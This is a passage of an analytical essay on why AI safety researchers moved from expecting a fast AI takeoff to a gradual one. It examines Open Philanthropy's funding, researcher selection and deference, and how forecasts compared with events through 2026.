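| Redwood Research | $10.7m (August 2022) | $10.7m |
| Fellowships for PhD students | $1.2m (2018), $2.3m (2019), $2.3m (2020), $1.0m (2021), $1.8m (2022) | $8.7m |

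The OpenAI grant was worth $10 million a year for three years, more than Farquhar's estimate for the whole field in 2016. But it supported OpenAI in general, and most of OpenAI's work then was on making AI more capable.

*Open Philanthropy’s AI grants*, an analysis of 107 grants, found that the foundation's yearly total rose by about $9 million a year between 2015 and 2021, after adjusting for inflation. The trend is uncertain because it is based on only seven yearly totals, and a straight line explains just 42% of the variation between them. If there were no real trend, a slope at least this steep in either direction would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

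The fellowships were the most direct attempt to bring in machine learning researchers. Open Philanthropy chose the first seven fellows from more than 180 applicants in 2018, and four from 397 applicants in 2021. It looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI, and let the students decide which research would be most useful. The five classes had about 40 fellows in total. Even if all 40 had become full-time safety researchers, they would have made up only about 14% of the technical researchers in McAleese's count. The programme could have changed the field in other ways, for example by making AI safety more respectable in universities.

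Few other donors gave on this scale. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety. The next-largest fund, backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had given about $53 million since 2019. The cryptocurrency-funded FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million in 2022 before it collapsed. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many individual researchers, got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy that year. AI companies paid for their own safety teams, which the overview estimates cost around $32 million a year, based on rough guesses about staff numbers, salaries and overheads.

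Open Philanthropy (2017) didn't mention takeoff speed when it explained its grant to OpenAI. It thought OpenAI might become extremely important if transformative AI came within about 20 years, and wanted to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety. It also said predicting events more than ten years ahead was very hard, so it preferred to build a field that could respond to many situations.

The foundation's doubts about MIRI were mostly about methods. According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2016), the foundation's technical advisers agreed that MIRI's theoretical research was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Someone who expected a sudden takeoff could share that judgement, because deep learning might produce one, and someone who expected gradual progress would also want to fund research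 on deep learning. The pattern of grants therefore can't show whether the foundation had a preference about takeoff speed.

### Links between the foundation and the people who made the case

Open Philanthropy disclosed several relationships when it published the OpenAI grant. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. As part of the grant, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its work on safety and governance. Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" eleven months later.

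The links continued after the essay. Cotra developed her forecast in discussions with Christiano and Amodei. In 2021 the Amodeis and several colleagues founded Anthropic, whose early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor. Christiano left OpenAI that year and founded the Alignment Research Center, which received $265,000 from Open Philanthropy in March 2022 and $1.25 million in November. Redwood received its $10.7 million grant four months after Shlegeris, who helped run it, published his essay on how takeoff speed should affect research plans.

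Outsiders can't compile a complete list of such links. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing them with its grants, and it removed most of the older disclosures from its website. It continued to record and consider the links internally.

Given the published links, the foundation's staff probably heard Christiano's arguments early and in detail, and Christiano, Karnofsky and Cotra shouldn't be counted as three people who reached similar views independently. But the links don't show that anyone adopted a view for money or made a grant to reward one, and friends and colleagues often share opinions because they have argued about them at length.

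### An example that separates changed minds from new arrivals

Suppose a field has 100 veterans who on average give gradual takeoff a 35% chance. A few years later, their average has risen to 55%, and 200 newcomers have joined who give it 70%. The average for the whole field is now:

(100 × 55% + 200 × 70%) ÷ 300 = 65%

The field's average has risen from 35% to 65%. If nobody had joined, it would have risen only to 55%. On this calculation, veterans changing their minds account for 20 percentage points of the rise and newcomers for the other 10.

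The split between new arrivals and changed minds depends on which is counted first. If the newcomers had joined and the veterans had stayed at 35%, the average would have been about 58%. New arrivals would then account for 23 points and changed minds for only 7. Counting the newcomers first shows how much lower the final average would be if no veteran had moved, while counting the veterans first shows how far their own opinion moved. Both calculations are correct, so someone who wants to credit either argument or recruitment can choose the one that favors it.

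Two surveys of average opinion couldn't separate the causes. If no veteran had changed their estimate and the newcomers had given gradual takeoff an 80% chance, the average would still have risen from 35% to 65%.

The August 2020 survey is more useful here because 69% of respondents said they had lowered their own probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario. Recruiting people who already held different opinions can't produce this result. The survey also came before most of the field's growth and before Redwood and Anthropic were founded. If respondents remembered their earlier views correctly, many researchers had changed their minds by then, though about a scenario that combined fast takeoff with several other claims.

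The 69% figure can't replace the veterans' 20 points in the example, because it measures how many people moved, not how far. If nobody else had moved, a 5-point drop in each of these people's probabilities would have lowered the average by about 3 points, and a 40-point drop would have lowered it by about 28.

The figure also leaves out much of the effect of recruitment. Someone who already doubted the scenario when they joined in 2019 and never changed their mind would be among the other 31%, even though their arrival lowered the field's average confidence in it. People who came to doubt fast takeoff and then left AI safety were probably not asked.

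People can also change their minds by deferring to colleagues. In the example, the veterans could have reached 55% without hearing any new arguments, by giving 57% of the weight to the newcomers' opinion and 43% to their own. In the first calculation, 20 points of the rise would still come from changed minds, although new arrivals would have caused all of it. Deferring in this way is reasonable if the colleagues have thought about the question independently, but otherwise it can produce the kind of information cascade that Shah worried about.

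### Selection and deference

Barnett's remarks about continuous takeoff came in a forum discussion of an essay by the economist Philip Trammell about how much weight to give the people who know the arguments for AI risk best. Trammell pointed out that someone who finds the first arguments weak usually stops reading. After a few rounds of arguments, most of the remaining readers will be people who found them persuasive, whether or not the conclusion is true.

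Suppose 1,000 people hear the case for AI risk in three rounds, and half of those remaining drop out after each round. That leaves 125 people who were convinced every time. Anyone who asks only these 125 experts will find that nearly all agree, and won't hear from the 875 who left.

One reader objected that anyone who keeps studying a false claim should eventually find the weaker arguments for it and the replies to them. That requires someone to have written the replies, and Garfinkel's interview with 80,000 Hours suggests that few people had. Very few sceptical experts had worked through the case for AI risk in detail, and apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, there was little writing about existential accidents to reply to.

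Another reader complained that prominent writers relied too heavily on a single line of argument, such as a sudden intelligence explosion. People who rejected that argument might leave without hearing any others. If this happened often, it would help explain why the majority view was once fast takeoff and later gradual takeoff. While fast takeoff was the usual introduction to AI risk, people who doubted it had less reason to stay. Once Christiano and others had described disasters without a sudden jump, people with those doubts could join the field and keep them. The average view would then move towards gradual takeoff even if nobody changed their mind about speed.

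Selection therefore gives people as much reason to doubt the majority view in 2014 as the one in 2022, but no reason to think fast takeoff is more likely.

Selection can also work through the choice of research topics. One participant in the discussion had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute to look for new problems related to the treacherous turn. This person thought researchers had dropped many of Bostrom's problems partly because they had made little progress and others had published convincing objections. The participant also cited well-funded organisations that needed tangible results and recent graduates who found very theoretical work unrewarding. The participant thought the change was good for the field overall, but worried that it was becoming socially unacceptable to work on long-term problems where success was uncertain. This is one person's impression, but funding could change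 what people study in this way without anyone telling them what to believe.

People who join a field have to take many of its arguments on trust, because nobody can check them all before choosing a career. Garfinkel, who wanted more scrutiny of the classic arguments, thought some of the newer ones were plausible but hard to evaluate because nobody had yet set them out at length. Newcomers who relied on Christiano in 2019 were therefore taking arguments on trust, much as those who relied on Bostrom in 2014 had done.

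A dominant funder can make this problem worse. If applicants know what the funder's staff believe, they may propose work that fits those beliefs, and other researchers may then mistake the number of such projects for independent support. Open Philanthropy acknowledged part of the risk in 2017, when it said it was often hesitant to provide too large a share of an organisation's money. It said it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget but less so with some of its other AI grants.

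Testing whether the money influenced opinion would require comparing proposals of similar quality that assumed different takeoff speeds, including rejected ones, but the foundation's public database lists only successful applications. It would also help to know whether researchers changed what they said about takeoff before or after their first grant.

### Whether the foundation backed only one side

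One objection to the funding explanation is that Open Philanthropy also funded the best-known believers in fast takeoff. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* records that the foundation made its first $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the institute's research. Fourteen months later, it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of the institute's budget. It also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran.

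Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains the increase. A highly regarded machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical, but the foundation now saw a reasonable chance that MIRI's unusual approach would prove extremely valuable. Its general opinion had changed little by 2019, when it added another $2.65 million. The largest grant, $7.7 million, came in 2020, after observers had described the move away from fast takeoff.

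These grants show that the foundation funded people who expected a sudden jump, which rules out the simplest version of the funding explanation. MIRI's leaders also kept their views while relying on the foundation for a large part of their budget, so accepting its money didn't require agreeing with its advisers.

But a funder can change the balance of a field without ending anyone's funding. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $14.5 million in a single round, described in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. MIRI had received almost exactly the same amount in general support from its four grants between 2016 and 2020. Money for deep learning could pay for many new researchers, while MIRI stayed at about ten. Some of the new researchers may have expected a fast takeoff, but no one surveyed them, and the size of the grants shows only who could afford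 to hire.

### Whether the arguments came before the growth

The other reply is that Christiano and Grace published their case in February 2018, before most of the new researchers arrived. This is true of the largest wave of growth, which began around 2020. That wave can't explain why Hanson, Barnett and others had noticed a shift by 2019, or why so many of the researchers surveyed in August 2020 had already become less worried about "Superintelligence".

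The reply is less convincing for the years around 2016. Before "Takeoff speeds" appeared, CHAI had opened, DeepMind and OpenAI had begun to hire safety researchers, and the foundation had made its $30 million grant. Few people joined the field, but it was small enough that they could have shifted its average opinion. If it grew from 30 people in 2017 to 50 in 2020 and nobody left, 40% of its members in 2020 were new. If newcomers and veterans held the opinions in the invented example, the average would have risen from 35% to 49% without any veteran changing their mind.

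The order of events also can't show what persuaded the people who came later. A student who read Christiano's essay in 2018 and joined Redwood in 2021 would count as a new arrival in the calculation, even if the essay had changed their mind. So would someone who joined for the salary or the chance to work on language models and picked up the same view from colleagues. Headcounts and lists of grants can't distinguish between these cases.

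## Predictions from the debate compared with events since 2022

Gradual takeoff could be right even if researchers adopted the view for poor reasons. Events since 2022 offer some test of it, although the two sides had struggled to name any events before AI became overwhelmingly powerful on which their predictions differed.

### What each side expected

Christiano's main prediction was that AI would have a huge economic impact before growth became explosive. In 2023 he quantified this, predicting that general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI could double world output in a single year. He thought fast takeoff implied a smaller figure, perhaps anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion.

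Yudkowsky expected little economic warning. In a comment on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he listed events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. They included the world economy doubling over four years before the world ended, and programmers of ordinary ability earning $10 million a year. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth but didn't expect many such programmers.

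| What people could observe | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI revenue before explosive growth | Tens of trillions of dollars | No figure, but far less |
| World economic growth | A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling | About 5% a year until the end |
| Gains from a single clever idea | Soon rarely worth more than four times the computing power | Sometimes much larger |
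| AI speeding up AI research | A period of modest speed-up first | Little effect until AI can improve itself unaided |

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to put numbers on only one of their disagreements, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students work on six problems over two days. They estimated the chance that an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under the usual time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years.

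Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility rather than money. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit (log₂ of 16 ÷ 8), because he had given the event twice the probability. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit (log₂ of 92 ÷ 84).

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad and finished one point short of gold, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a system that had solved five, enough for gold. The deadline caused some confusion because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by the end of 2025". In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano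 hoped to settle the matter on the stricter wording, which required an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Neither company's system solved the hardest problem in 2025, so Christiano's 4% prediction survived.

Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Doubling odds of 3 to 7 gives 6 to 7, or 46%, which is close to his estimate. But he had also warned that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in AI that proves theorems.

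The warning is more persuasive than the planned update. Christiano based his 8% on old problems and medal thresholds, not on a theory of takeoff. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%, which they could have done without expecting a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes the 2025 medals as incremental progress, mainly in reliability, because the problems the systems solved were of easy or medium difficulty and AI could already solve similar ones. Going from four problems to five in a year looks like steady improvement, and Christiano's mistake was expecting it to take much longer. One reader of the bet later noted that people had tended to confuse his belief in smooth progress with his belief that powerful AI was far off.

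### Emergent abilities

Language models seemed to provide a better example of sudden jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

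Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied the following year in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the jump often came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model adding numbers gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p⁵. As p rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

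When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic in this gentler way, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under just two harsh scoring rules. They made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough measure.

This is good evidence that the models crossed no hidden threshold of understanding. It supports Christiano less than it seems to, because his prediction was about usefulness, and the harsh measure often reflects usefulness better. For example, a customer has no use for an invoice with one of its five digits wrong. Smooth improvement in the models can therefore still produce a fairly abrupt change in what people will buy, as smooth improvement in aircraft did with transatlantic flight. Such changes also remained difficult to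 forecast. When OpenAI published figures for its models' loss in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Christiano's prediction about clever ideas did worse. He had said he would soon be very surprised by anything worth more than a fourfold increase in training compute. In 2023 Davidson and several colleagues examined ways of improving a model after its main training, such as prompting it to reason step by step. They estimated that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on the relevant tests, and some more than twentyfold.

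In 2024 companies began releasing "reasoning" models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* show faster progress from about that time. The fourth, based on programming tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. The change is hard to credit to a single idea, because developers also began using more computing power to produce answers in the same few months. Still, researchers evidently had some of Yudkowsky's "secrets" left to find after billions of dollars of investment in AI.

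### Revenue and the world economy

In early 2023 Christiano guessed that general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion that year and $10 billion a year within two or three more. Revenue grew faster than that. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported that the company's annualized revenue alone was $2 billion at the end of 2023, $6 billion at the end of 2024 and over $20 billion at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's was about $9 billion. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in 2026, and that revenue from the leading models seemed to be growing faster than before.

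Christiano proposed a way to use these sums as evidence. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff expects AI revenue to reach somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion before the jump, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Revenue above $1 billion rules out two of the six, which favours slow takeoff by 3 to 2. Revenue of $30 billion, roughly the two companies' combined rate at the end of 2025, rules out about 58% of the full range on a logarithmic scale and favours slow takeoff by a factor of 2.4. Someone who initially gave fast takeoff a one-in-three chance would now give it about 17%.

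Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, rejected this calculation when Christiano put it to him. Byrnes thought language models were a different kind of thing from the AI that would take off, so his belief in fast takeoff didn't imply any prediction about how much they would earn. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium but is no less credible for that. He also thought it had long been obvious that ordinary software could earn over $1 billion a year, since the translation industry alone is worth about $60 billion.

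Christiano replied that predicting a sudden takeoff requires the stronger claim that weaker systems won't transform the world first, and that each tenfold rise in those systems' revenue makes this claim harder to believe. He asked Byrnes why revenue could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

Both had a point. The factor of 2.4 depends on a range that Christiano chose for his opponents, and someone who always expected a plateau at around $1 trillion has not yet been proved wrong. But the revenue is evidence against part of what Yudkowsky argued in 2021, when he doubted that weaker AI could do much profitable work that regulators would allow. Much of Anthropic's income has come from AI that writes software, one of the lightly regulated industries Cotra had suggested to him.

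World output was still growing by about 3% a year in 2025. Revenue of $30 billion is less than 0.03% of world output, so no effect on growth would have been visible under either view.

OpenAI's revenue grew tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year, which happens to be almost exactly the rate that separates slow takeoff from fast in Christiano's simple model of the doubling test. If the two companies' combined revenue kept growing at that rate from the end of 2025, a one-year doubling of world output would begin in about 2033, and a small change in the rate would determine whether the takeoff counted as slow or fast. Revenue isn't the same as output, and few industries keep up such growth for long. No one can yet say whether the economy is on course to pass the test.

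### Whether AI research has sped up

By 2025, observers had begun to find signs of faster progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. This length had been doubling about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which it doubled every three and a half months for recent models, which raises the yearly increase from just over threefold to about tenfold.

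In November 2026, Cotra and Denain published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models, using text from the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra, who had written the biological anchors report, was by then at METR. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

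Nine months at the new rate equals about five years of progress at the earlier rate, which puts the gain a little over four years ahead of trend by AI Impacts' measure. That is well short of the ten years AI Impacts required for a discontinuity. The result is still awkward for people who had found scaling laws reassuring, because loss was the quantity they had most expected to improve smoothly.

The old trend may have been unusually poor. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI's pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text) improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power it already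 had. This is an overhang like the one in the old argument for fast takeoff, except that human researchers built it up and released it. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI admitted that its test data were limited.

Two indexes of AI ability show no similar break. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a better base model needn't produce an equal improvement in the finished system. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining.

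METR had also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up research there. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

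Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, later added a rival explanation to that running thread. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when nobody credited AI agents with the change, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI-assisted research were driving a general acceleration, one might expect a company to speed up more than once. Two single speed-ups at different times look more like two companies adopting the same training method.

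By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work with people still involved. Yet on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

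Both statements can be true. If AI does 30% of the steps in a research project ten times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the project goes only 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.03)). If research is also getting harder, AI could be contributing a lot while overall progress stays on its earlier trend. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim the process could run on its own. The safety report deserves more weight on speed because it was written to assess that, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining a successful run of product releases to a newspaper.

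Faster progress alone doesn't favour either side of the takeoff debate, since both expected AI to speed up AI research eventually. The useful evidence is that AI now gives researchers real but limited help, while people still do essential parts of the work. Christiano predicted such a period, but it had little importance in Yudkowsky's picture. The evidence would be stronger if the period lasted, though even on Christiano's view it could end soon.

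### "Slow" takeoff and the defence of a sudden jump

As forecasts got shorter, the old labels became harder to use. Davidson thought "slow takeoff" was a misnomer for his own three-year forecast and preferred to state a length. Byrnes called his view "probably fast takeoff" and defined fast takeoff as less than two years from when researchers widely know how AGI works to when AI transforms everything. The two forecasts start from different points, but they are closer than a reader would expect from the labels alone.

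Byrnes set out his case at length in 2025, in a pair of posts called "Foom & Doom". He still thought a small team with modest hardware might take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent. He guessed that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance thought language models were on a smooth path to superintelligence, and he wrote that many of them treated the older scenario as a joke. This is one dissenter's impression, but it suggests how far the working assumption had spread.

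Byrnes expected language models to level off as assistants to clever people, because they are good at recombining ideas from their training but poor at inventing new concepts, noticing contradictions and permanently learning from both. His argument therefore doesn't rely on language models making a sudden leap. He thought a different design might do these things well enough to repeat them indefinitely, much as AlphaZero improved by playing against itself, and that progress could be extremely fast once somebody got such a loop to work.

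One researcher who expected a slower takeoff replied that there was about a 3% chance of a small team with fewer than the equivalent of 32 advanced AI chips going from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. But they gave a 10% chance of some jump worth at least two years of progress before AI could fully automate AI research, and thought people in AI safety tended to underrate this possibility. They considered the enormous investment in AI about twice as likely if takeoff were gradual than if it were fast, which should barely change the view of someone who had started out confident in a fast takeoff.

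So far language models haven't levelled off. METR's update that November was titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This counts against Byrnes's expectation of a plateau, but less against his claim about what a new kind of AI could do. Smooth progress in language models can't refute that claim until they can do all of AI research. If they reach that point before a new kind of AI appears, any later breakthrough will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed, as Christiano predicted.
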